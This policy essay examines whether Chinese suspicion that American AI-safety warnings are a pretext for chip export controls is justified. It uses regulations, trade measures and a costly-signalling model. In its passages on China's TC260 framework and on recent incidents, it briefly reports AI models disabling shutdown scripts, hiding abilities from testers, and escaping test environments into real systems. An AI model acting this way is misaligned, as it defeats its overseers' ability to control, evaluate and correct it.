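Some of China's most senior computer scientists have warned of AI catastrophe as strongly as their American counterparts. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that AI was a new species many times more powerful than people, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave the UN Security Council a similar warning in 2023. He also signed that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

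Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, helped start a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists in 2023. At the fifth, in London in April 2026, participants warned that groups with little technical skill might within a year have some of the cyberattack methods that states use, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). Interest in AI risk extends beyond this circle. Fudan University, where scholars wrote the critique of Anthropic's appeal, also produced a report in July 2026 on risk and ethics in the "age of superintelligence", *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

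Chinese technical experts were discussing catastrophic risk by the late 2010s (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*), years before the chip controls. These scientists have no reason to invent a danger for Washington's benefit, so their warnings are strong evidence against the version of the charge in which the fear is invented. The warnings are not evidence against the other three versions, which don't deny the danger.

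#### How China got an AI safety institute

When Britain and the United States announced government institutes for AI safety at the end of 2023, several Chinese experts wanted China to have one too. Over the following year, groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become China's institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it. In February 2025, alongside a summit in Paris, the experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities and research centres. Yao, Zeng and the policy scholar Xue Lan were among its leading figures, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, promoted it abroad.

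Singer and colleagues concluded from dozens of interviews and hundreds of documents that the concern of the association's founders about AI safety looked genuine, but that the government probably backed them mainly to have a seat in international discussions. In mid-2025 the association seemed to have no budget or staff of its own, while Britain's institute had £50 million a year and over 100 employees. The association's website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order.

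### What the government has put in writing

Chinese leaders themselves now speak of losing control of AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries could create a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. These remarks are not a balanced selection, because MIRI, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, collected them for being encouraging.

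The most detailed official account of AI risks comes from a series of frameworks written by TC260, a national standards committee, under the guidance of China's internet regulator. In the first, from September 2024, the committee did not rule out that a future AI might gather resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. Chinese authorities would find it hard to shut down a model that had copied itself elsewhere. A year later, the committee added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) also finds growing concern in the second version about misuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter.

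TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay and much too soon to be a response to it. It says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for vigilance over whether the technology will outrun human control. It lists cases in which models disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to get a better score. The last case resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. TC260 would hardly have passed such cases on to Chinese companies as warnings if it had thought American accounts of misbehaving AI were propaganda.

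But the committee also calls innovation the "first priority". Its list of AI safety risks includes the export controls and technological monopolies of "individual countries", which can cut off supplies of chips and software. One official document therefore contains both a warning about runaway AI and a complaint about American trade policy under the heading of safety.

Other officials rank the dangers differently. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risks that did not mention human extinction. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Chen worried most about deepfakes and influence operations damaging social stability, and then about cyberattacks. Chen named advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, as a threat to Chinese infrastructure.

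The researcher Gabriel Wagner, quoted by The News International, nevertheless sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

### Conviction or bargaining tool?

The pretext charge is useful to Beijing whether or not anyone there believes it, because it supports the case for lifting the chip controls. If Washington is misusing safety language to justify the controls, it ought to lift them. TC260 describes the controls themselves as a safety risk, which would make lifting them a contribution to safety. Chinese diplomats raised the restrictions at the 2024 Geneva talks, in a meeting about shared risks.

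There is also decent evidence that many people hold the suspicion sincerely. Zhang's baffled acquaintance had nothing to gain by pretending in a casual conversation. Liu joked in his post that part of it might not get past the censors, which someone repeating a government line would be unlikely to do. Ding has argued in ChinAI that Chinese thinkers misperceive American technology strategy, which would make their suspicion mistaken but sincere. Zhang traces some of the suspicion to a conspiratorial way of thinking that dates from the Mao era, in which analysts look for a coordinated plan and miss the disagreements among Americans.

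Sincere suspicion and a bargaining tactic to obtain chips would both explain what Chinese newspapers print now, but they would lead to different behaviour if circumstances changed. If American companies accepted a costly limit on their own training while Washington kept its chip controls, a sincere sceptic would have reason to reconsider, but a negotiator who only wanted chips would go on making the accusation. If Washington allowed the chip sales and American companies raced ahead as before, the negotiator could drop the accusation, while the sceptic would still doubt that the warnings were sincere.

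Something a little like the second case happened in the summer of 2025, when Washington let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a deliberately weakened chip. Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security flaws and discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. A government that complained about the controls only to get more chips would probably have welcomed the sale. But Beijing may have been protecting Chinese chipmakers or holding out for better chips, so the episode is only weak evidence that the suspicion is sincere.

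The case that the suspicion is sincere is most convincing for the technologists. The evidence for the ministries is mixed, and officials there may both sincerely hold the suspicion and find it useful, since they have little reason to examine a useful belief closely.

### The same suspicion in reverse

Western sceptics can make the same argument against China. Chinese leaders say they fear losing control of AI, but they ask for fewer restrictions on China and do little to restrain their own developers. Their talk of shared danger may therefore be a way to get the chip controls loosened or to slow down the Americans. ChinaTalk comes close to this argument when it reads Xi's 2023 initiative as using Western safety language to promote China's access to AI.

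A milder doubt is whether China and the West mean the same thing by "AI safety". The Chinese term *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and Wang argues that Beijing sees ideological control as a core part of "AI safety". Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in 2025 that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, urged caution about that belief and cited a safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies signed in December 2024 as an example of "imagined convergence".

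China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal for a slowdown, which counts against the idea that China's safety talk is a trick to slow America, the leader in AI. If it were, one might have expected the government to accept at once, or at least to ask for the slowdown without the chip controls attached.

The other half of the Western suspicion, that China does not restrain its own developers, is easier to check. The main Chinese measures are these:

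| Measure | Does it bind developers? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm register, since 2022 | Yes | Information about algorithms in public use |
| Generative AI regulation, 2023 | Yes | Safety assessments, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output |
| Safety commitments by 17 companies, 2024 | No, a voluntary pledge | Safety practices at firms including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent |
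| AI Safety and Development Association, 2025 | No | International dialogue and advice |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Partly, as official guidelines | Detecting and blocking improper behaviour; leaving final decisions to users |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | No, guidance | The whole range of risks, including loss of control |

None of these measures caps the computing power a company may use for training, or requires it to stop if a model turns out to be dangerous. The binding rules mostly cover the content AI produces for the public, although the agent guidelines are a step towards regulating its actions. Anthropic has proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official said the government was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

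Voluntary rules are somewhat more binding in China than elsewhere, however. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng, in a state television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), acknowledged that Framework 3.0 was not compulsory but said regulators could use it as a standard when supervising companies. Chinese executives also know that the state can punish people who displease it. Beijing could probably halt a training run faster than Washington could, but there is no public sign that it has ever done so out of fear of losing control.

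The third step of the pretext argument was that someone truly afraid would show restraint. By that rule Xi's warnings are also a pretext, and a Chinese critic who rejects this conclusion has to accept the same excuses from Americans. The critic could reply that China is behind, so its laboratories add less to the danger, but this is becoming less convincing. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

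## Whom do Western measures actually restrain?

The second step of the pretext argument is that Western measures restrain China more than they restrain the people who adopt them. That is largely true of the American government's measures but not of the European Union's AI law. For the companies that warn about AI, it depends on the measure.

The table lists the main measures of 2025 and 2026, along with older ones that still matter, and gives the official reasons for each. "AI danger" covers both loss of control and misuse.

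| Measure | Who adopted it | Who bears the burden | Official reason | Loosened since? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022 onwards | US government | Chinese AI companies; Nvidia loses sales | Military use, national security | Yes, for some older chips |
| Controls on chipmaking machines | US, Dutch and Japanese governments | Chinese chipmakers; toolmakers lose sales | Military use, national security | No, and senators want them tighter |
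| Rule on renting chips abroad, November 2026 | US government | Chinese AI companies, foreign data centres, Nvidia | National security | No |
| Ban on Chinese-owned customers, September 2025 | Anthropic | Chinese-owned companies anywhere; Anthropic loses sales | National security | No sign of it |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Everyone not on the list, and Anthropic | AI danger (cyberattacks) | Yes, the list grew in June |
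| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government | Anthropic and all its customers | National security | Anthropic has since released later versions |
| Advisory on distillation, September 2026 | US law enforcement agencies | Chinese developers | Theft of technology | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | China has no part in joint testing | AI danger | China is still outside |
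| AI Act, rules for large models, August 2025 | European Union | Anyone selling such models in the EU, mostly American companies | AI danger, among others | Not for the largest models |
| State laws on frontier AI, 2025 | California and New York | Large developers, mostly American | AI danger | No, but the White House opposes them |
| Duty to report large training runs, 2023 | US government | American developers | AI danger, national security | Revoked in January 2025 |

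American officials usually cite military power, national security or theft to justify the measures aimed at China, and rarely the danger of AI itself. Lawmakers have used that danger mainly to justify rules for companies in their own markets, and those rules place little burden on the companies. The imbalance that Chinese critics complain about is therefore real, but American officials seldom use AI safety as the excuse for it.

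### Chips and rented computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country, because the American controls covered shipping hardware but not using it over the internet. On 16 November the Commerce Department closed much of that gap. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres must now identify their end users if they serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. Sales of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need additional licences.

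The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives national security as the reason for the rule. It calls the hardware "super intelligence" chips but does not warn about superintelligence.

The rule also hurts an American company. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), although Nvidia expects demand from other buyers to make up for it. No Western safety law costs an American company anything close to that. But Nvidia fought the chip controls for years, so the harm to its business isn't evidence that the people who imposed them are afraid of AI.

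Pressure for tighter controls on chipmaking machines continues. China already cannot legally buy the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Bills in the US Senate would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on other chipmaking equipment.

The controls burden Chinese companies less in practice than the rules suggest. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, perhaps in data centres abroad. Chinese developers have also adapted. Jin and colleagues tracked how often people copied language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to build their own versions. Around major American policy events, these copies, called "forks", rose by 0.143 per project per week among projects linked to China and by 0.012 among American ones. Chinese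 research also moved towards methods that need less computing power. The timing is consistent with a response to the controls but doesn't prove one.

### Access to American models

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers inside China to companies anywhere that are majority-owned from China or other restricted regions. An executive told the Financial Times at the time that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that no other frontier company had gone so far. Chhabra presented the ban as part of a duty to put America's national security first.

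That was a real sacrifice, but it is stronger evidence that Anthropic fears the Chinese state than that it fears AI, since the company kept selling the same models to its other customers.

The restricted release of Mythos Preview is better evidence of worry about the technology, because Anthropic gave up sales and shut out most American companies along with the Chinese ones. In April 2026 Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers, and kept it from the public because attackers might use it. The Fudan University analysis reports that about 40 organisations got access at first, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. By June about 150 organisations, including NATO, had access across more than 15 countries.

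A Chinese security official would still notice that a Western military alliance was on the list, and might remember that the National Security Agency was using the model for offensive operations. But when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, Chinese users get the fix too.

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the oddest entry in the table. Anthropic took both models offline to comply (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026), so American customers lost them too. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had apparently found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic complained that it had received no details of the security concern (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*,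 2026), and argued that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the government was worried about.

If the reported reason is right, the US government restrained an American company because its product was dangerous, something Chinese critics say it never does. But the terms of the order don't fit that reason well. An American criminal can exploit a weak safeguard as easily as a foreign criminal can, so an order that excluded only foreigners looks more like an attempt to protect a strategic asset.

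### Distillation and the safety institutes

On 8 September 2026, American law enforcement agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the accusation a "deliberate attack on China's development", according to *China Rejects US Accusations Regarding AI, Calls It Deliberate Attack* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

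An advisory does not punish anyone, but it may lead to penalties. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) describes a proposal for phased, escalating sanctions and a coalition of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against distillation. Companies sometimes also argue that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. That may be true, but they would want to stop competitors from copying their work even if AI were harmless, so their opposition to distillation is weak evidence of whether their fear is sincere.

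China's absence from the network of AI safety institutes is a different kind of grievance. Nine countries and the European Union launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024 to share methods for testing advanced models. China had no institute to send then, because its own association dates from February 2025, but it has remained outside the network since.

The network makes no binding rules, so China loses little by its absence. But that absence is awkward for governments that describe AI risk as a danger to everyone. If they fear an accident in any laboratory, they should want the country with the second-strongest AI industry to test its models well. The American institute has since moved further from that idea. In 2025 the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the institute's name and told it to assess foreign competitors' models, and the institute soon published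 a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

### What binds Western companies at home

The European Union has the most demanding rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that sell a model trained with more than 10^25 operations to test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The leading American models passed that threshold some time ago. The official code of practice lists loss of control as one of the risks. The European Commission can fine violators up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and order a model off the European market.

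These duties apply equally to Chinese companies that sell in Europe, but most models above the threshold are American. The Act is therefore a counterexample to the second step of the argument, although a Chinese critic could reply that Europe is restraining American companies rather than its own.

California's SB 53 binds AI developers in the United States, which leads the field. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report dangerous incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027.

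Neither state limits how powerful a model may become. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* faults Anthropic's head for recommending such transparency laws as the right place to start. Amodei thought dangerously powerful AI might be one or two years away, but it had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass even SB 53. The newsletter, which itself takes AI risk seriously, concluded that such timid requests made his warnings easy to dismiss as hype.

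Federal measures restrain American companies even less. In October 2023, two weeks after tightening the chip controls, President Biden ordered American companies to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and that December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the Fudan analysis, an executive order of 2 June 2026 acknowledged that frontier models carry national security risks but relied on voluntary partnerships.

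This sequence is the best evidence for the second step. The American government abolished its main binding rule on its own frontier developers and kept its chip controls on China. Chinese companies must still pass their own government's safety checks, which are mostly political. Sun counts 748 completed registrations of generative AI services by the end of 2025, each requiring a security self-assessment of more than 100 pages.

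### Chip sales that suit neither fear nor containment

Washington has also repeatedly agreed to allow sales to China of chips it had withheld. The first case was the weakened H20, which the Trump administration restricted in April 2025 and began to license in July. In August it announced that the government would take 15% of the proceeds, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The H200 is far more powerful. In testimony on 2 December 2025, Chhabra urged the administration to resist pressure to sell China chips of that class. Less than a week later, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. Under the rules issued in January 2026, officials reviewed applications case by case, and the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to The Express Tribune's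 *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Selling H200 chips to China helps more laboratories train powerful models, which a government would hardly do if it feared AI itself or was bent on containment. Sun concludes that the administration was using export controls to set a price. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that runs the controls, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

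Beijing then kept most of the chips out. In July Kessler told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia then stopped shipping without explaining why.

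The Chinese government had therefore become the main obstacle for this chip, though not for the better ones that Washington still bans. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that the government would rather create demand for China's own chip industry. Local subsidies also favor Chinese chips. One development zone in Beijing repays 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30% if it doesn't, according to Sun.

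A Chinese critic can still see the chip sales as part of a plan to contain China. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the idea was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. Selling older chips while holding back the newest is a sensible way to stay ahead, and it resembles the "sliding scale" that Washington abandoned in 2022. But if both banning and selling chips count as proof of containment, neither is strong evidence of it.

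A simpler explanation is that Trump had conflicting goals, including tariff revenue, a trade truce and a lead over China, and that his priorities shifted. In November 2026 he suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Trump made the remark on the day the new rule on rented chips came out, as he left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi.

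### The people who warn and the government that acts

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes another of his statements: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China's foreign ministry also dismissed Amodei's proposal, so the two governments more or less agreed on this point.

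Trump's tone softened later that autumn. In October he announced a task force on superintelligence, and in early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

A president who calls the danger of AI a hoax may want to hold China back, but he is not using that danger as a pretext, since he gives other reasons. The accusation fits the Biden administration better, because it warned of serious AI risks and also wrote the chip rules. But it justified those rules by citing military use, and it imposed at least a reporting requirement on American companies.

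One person's words are generally a poor guide to another's motives. Suppose a doctor warns of an epidemic, and the government responds by closing the border to a single country it dislikes. We might wonder if the doctor had asked for the closure or owned shares in a company that profited from it, but we wouldn't conclude that the doctor had invented the disease.

By this standard, the researchers who signed the 2023 pause letter are not responsible for the chip controls, which they did not ask for. Anthropic is partly responsible, because it lobbied for the controls and banned Chinese-owned customers on its own initiative. But Trump approved the H200 sales against Anthropic's advice, and six months later his Commerce Department issued the order that took Anthropic's newest models offline. These decisions suggest that Anthropic and the government are not carrying out a common plan.

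#### Why Chinese readers treat them as one

Chinese readers nevertheless have some reason to see a single actor. Before joining Anthropic, Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the White House under Jake Sullivan. The Senate testimony called for the United States and its allies to keep "as large of a lead as possible", the phrase Sullivan used to announce the new chip policy in 2022. The Fudan authors also note that in May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on its classified networks.

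They end their paper by joking that perhaps Trump and Lutnick had read Anthropic's appeal for a pause closely and decided to act in time. They presumably don't believe this, but the joke works because the company's warning and the government's order came eight days apart.

American journalists also sometimes connect AI safety with chip restrictions. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, writes that the November rule reflects growing concern about AI's dangers in hacking and bioweapon design. In the passage quoted from the rule, the stated aim is instead to stop companies from "countries of concern" training advanced models on American chips. A Chinese reader of the article could easily conclude that Washington had used AI safety to justify the rule.

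Chinese people's experience with their own government probably adds to the suspicion. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to a $2 billion takeover by Meta. Beijing barred its founders from leaving the country and in April 2026 ordered the parties to call off the deal. People who have watched a government do this to a company that had already moved abroad may find it hard to believe that an American AI company sets its own policy on China.

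Anthropic makes the same assumption about Chinese companies. Under its ownership rule, it treats a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore or London as a possible instrument of the Chinese state, whatever the firm's managers say they want. The assumption is more likely to hold for Chinese companies than for American ones, since Anthropic itself refused the Pentagon's demands and took the government to court. But a laboratory in Hangzhou that can't buy Nvidia's best chips or an Anthropic subscription has little reason to care about that difference.

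## Why restraining others is weak evidence of fear

Officials in Beijing cannot see whether their American counterparts are afraid of AI. They do know that the United States bans the sale of advanced chips to China, and that no American law limits how powerful a model an American company may train. Those who make the pretext argument infer from this that American officials are not afraid. They reason that someone truly afraid would restrain himself. The evidence supports their inference only to the extent that unafraid governments would act this way more often than frightened ones.

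In a simple model, there are only two kinds of government. A fearful state is afraid of an AI catastrophe, and an ambitious state wants an advantage over its rival. Both can make speeches about extinction, so the speeches don't help an observer tell them apart. Political scientists worked on much the same problem during the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow each wanted to know whether the other was arming out of fear or ambition. They learned to look for costly signals, which are acts that show what an actor wants because an actor with other aims would not do them.

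### Which signals deserve belief

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, an actor can send signals easily, but indices would take too much sacrifice to fake or are too much a part of the actor. For example, an ambassador's promise not to invade an island is a signal, while his country's lack of ships that can land troops is an index.

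A signal that is hard to send is informative only if it is harder for people who lack the quality it is meant to show. The economist Michael Spence explained this in 1973, using education as an example. Employers can infer ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, but only if studying is harder for less able people. If everyone found it equally hard, able and less able people would have the same reasons to get a degree, and employers would learn nothing from it.

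*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs upfront, as when they spend money mobilising troops and cannot get it back. Or they can tie their hands so that they suffer later if they don't follow through, for instance by making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the second idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wanted to make American threats to fight for distant interests believable. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

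An AI company that abandons a half-finished training run loses the money it spent on it. A company can also bind itself by accepting a legal duty to stop at some level of capability. Publishing a policy that it can rewrite binds it only weakly, as with Anthropic's old rule about pausing, which the company dropped in February 2026.

Fearon was thinking mostly of threats, which a state makes believable by showing that it is willing to fight. A state that wants to look harmless has a different problem, because the gestures that would reassure its rival often leave it exposed. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) analyses this problem. In such models, a trustworthy state prefers cooperating with a partner to exploiting it, while an untrustworthy state prefers to exploit, so whichever state concedes first may be exploited. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states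 can reassure each other if they will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states will, because they can then make concessions so risky that only a trustworthy state would make them.

Kydd applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops without waiting for the West to do the same. A leader who planned to expand in Europe would have wanted to keep those troops. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* also strongly supported the direction of the effects the model predicts.

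Gorbachev reassured many Americans with reforms at home. Between 1986 and 1988 the number of exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from about 1,000 to 80,000 a year, and the government allowed much freer speech. The Soviet leadership could take these steps despite deep distrust because their benefits hardly depended on how Washington responded. A limit on AI training is riskier because a rival that ignores it may pull ahead, so even a government that is very frightened of AI might hesitate to adopt one.

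### A small model

Both fearful and ambitious states will restrain others whenever the advantage exceeds the cost. With chip controls, the advantage is the lead gained over the rival and the cost is mainly lost sales. A fearful state may have a further reason to adopt the controls, if it thinks a slower rival makes the world safer. But the lead can be reason enough for an ambitious state, so an observer can't tell from the controls which kind of state adopted them.

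A state that restrains itself, for example by capping its own AI training, loses something worth *k* and lowers the risk of catastrophe. The fearful state values that lower risk at *r*. The ambitious state gives it no value, because it doesn't believe in the danger or doesn't care enough about it. The cap is therefore worth *r − k* to the fearful state and *−k* to the ambitious one. If *r* is greater than *k*, only the fearful state adopts it.

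A cap may also persuade legislators or allies that the government takes AI danger seriously, and so lead them to support controls on the rival that they would otherwise have rejected. The ambitious state then gains *A − c − k* from the cap, and adopts it if the controls are worth more than the sacrifice. The table shows this calculation for *A* = 10, *c* = 4, *r* = 8 and *k* = 5.

| Measure | Gain to a fearful state | Gain to an ambitious state |
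|---|---|---|
| Controls on the rival | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Cap on itself | 8 − 5 = 3 | −5 |
| Cap that wins support for controls | 3 + 6 = 9 | 6 − 5 = 1 |

In the first row, both states would still gain if the controls cost 9 instead of 4. Nvidia's lost sales are therefore poor evidence of fear, however large they are.

#### From gains to probabilities

Real governments don't follow such a table exactly. They misjudge a policy's drawbacks, give in to lobbyists and change their minds, so an observer can only say that one kind of state is more likely than the other to take a given action. Suppose a Chinese analyst starts by thinking there is a 30% chance that the United States is a fearful state. Suppose also that 90% of fearful states and 80% of ambitious states would adopt chip controls.

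Out of 100 governments like this one, 30 are fearful, and 27 of those adopt controls. The other 70 are ambitious, and 56 of those adopt controls. So 27 of the 83 governments with controls are fearful, and after seeing the controls the analyst should raise the chance that this government is fearful from 30% to 32.5%. The controls are such weak evidence of fear that the analyst could reasonably ignore them.

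A cap is much more informative. If 40% of fearful states and 4% of ambitious ones would adopt it without any side benefit, the same calculation gives 12 fearful states for every 2.8 ambitious ones, and the analyst's estimate rises to 81%. If the cap also wins support for controls, and 30% of ambitious states therefore adopt it, the estimate reaches only 36%. If no cap appears, the estimate falls to 21% under the original adoption rates.

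These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often frightened governments restrain themselves. The results depend on the ratio between the two adoption rates, which is about 1.1 for the controls and 10 for the plain cap. They also depend on the starting estimate, as the table shows.

| What the analyst sees | Fearful states | Ambitious states | Starting from 10% | Starting from 30% | Starting from 60% |
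|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on the rival | 90% | 80% | 11% | 32.5% | 63% |
| Cap on itself | 40% | 4% | 53% | 81% | 94% |
| Cap that wins support for controls | 40% | 30% | 13% | 36% | 67% |
| No cap | 60% | 96% | 6% | 21% | 48% |

Someone who is almost sure that Washington is insincere would thus become undecided after a plain cap, while controls would not change the mind of either a sceptic or a believer.

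The drop from 81% to 36% has a parallel in research on war. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005), mobilising an army costs money but also makes a country more likely to win a war. Fearon's result then no longer holds, and countries can bluff, because a country that is less determined than it pretends still gains the military advantage.

*Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* finds that when a state rewards cooperation generously, hostile states have a strong incentive to cooperate too, so their cooperation reveals less about their intentions. If Beijing offered Washington a large trade concession in return for any cap on AI training, it might get the cap but would learn less about how much Washington fears AI.

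### What the missing cap does and doesn't prove

Since 2022, a Chinese analyst has seen chip controls but no American cap. If the two decisions are independent for each kind of state, these observations together lower the estimated probability that the government is afraid from 30% to about 23%. That is a reason for more suspicion, but 23% is far too high to support the fourth step of the pretext argument, that the fear must be a pretext.

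The disagreement is about what share of fearful states would cap themselves. The third step of the argument implies that the share is close to 100%. If it were 90%, the absence of a cap would cut the estimate from 30% to 4%, and the critics would be nearly right. If it were 10%, the estimate would fall only to 29%.

There are good reasons to think the number is well below 90%. One country's cap may lower the risk very little if its rival carries on, so *r* may be smaller than *k* even for a terrified government. Some people also believe that keeping a lead over the rival itself increases safety. And a frightened president may fail to get a law through Congress. But a state that is far ahead can slow down a little without losing its lead, which makes *k* small and a refusal harder to excuse.

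Finally, a state can be ambitious without being dishonest. Jake Sullivan was open about wanting the largest possible lead in chips. The model can't show whether anyone professes fear to justify measures they want for other reasons. It also leaves out the many people who both fear AI and want their country to win.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced a version of this problem in 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs and many of the people who had built them feared an arms race. On 12 September Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, went through a memorandum with President Truman proposing a direct approach to Stalin. Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020) recounts Stimson's warning that Soviet distrust of American motives would grow if the Americans merely negotiated with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip".

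The government instead prepared a plan for an international authority to take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy in stages. According to the Nuclear Museum, an early version, the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the plan took effect. Politicians would decide how long American production should continue.

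On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the final American proposal to the United Nations. The proposal, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), would have given a new authority control of all atomic activities "potentially dangerous to world security", starting with uranium and thorium, and the power to inspect every country. No permanent member of the Security Council could have used its veto to protect a violator. Once this system was working and punishments were in place, bomb production would stop, existing bombs would be disposed of, and the authority would receive full information on how to produce atomic energy.

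Much of the burden therefore fell on the Soviet Union first. One of the authority's earliest tasks was to survey the world's uranium, including deposits on Soviet territory, while the United States would keep its bombs until the controls worked. Baruch said that a country giving up "winning weapons" needed "more than words to reassure it". Soviet leaders could have said the same about an American promise to disarm later.

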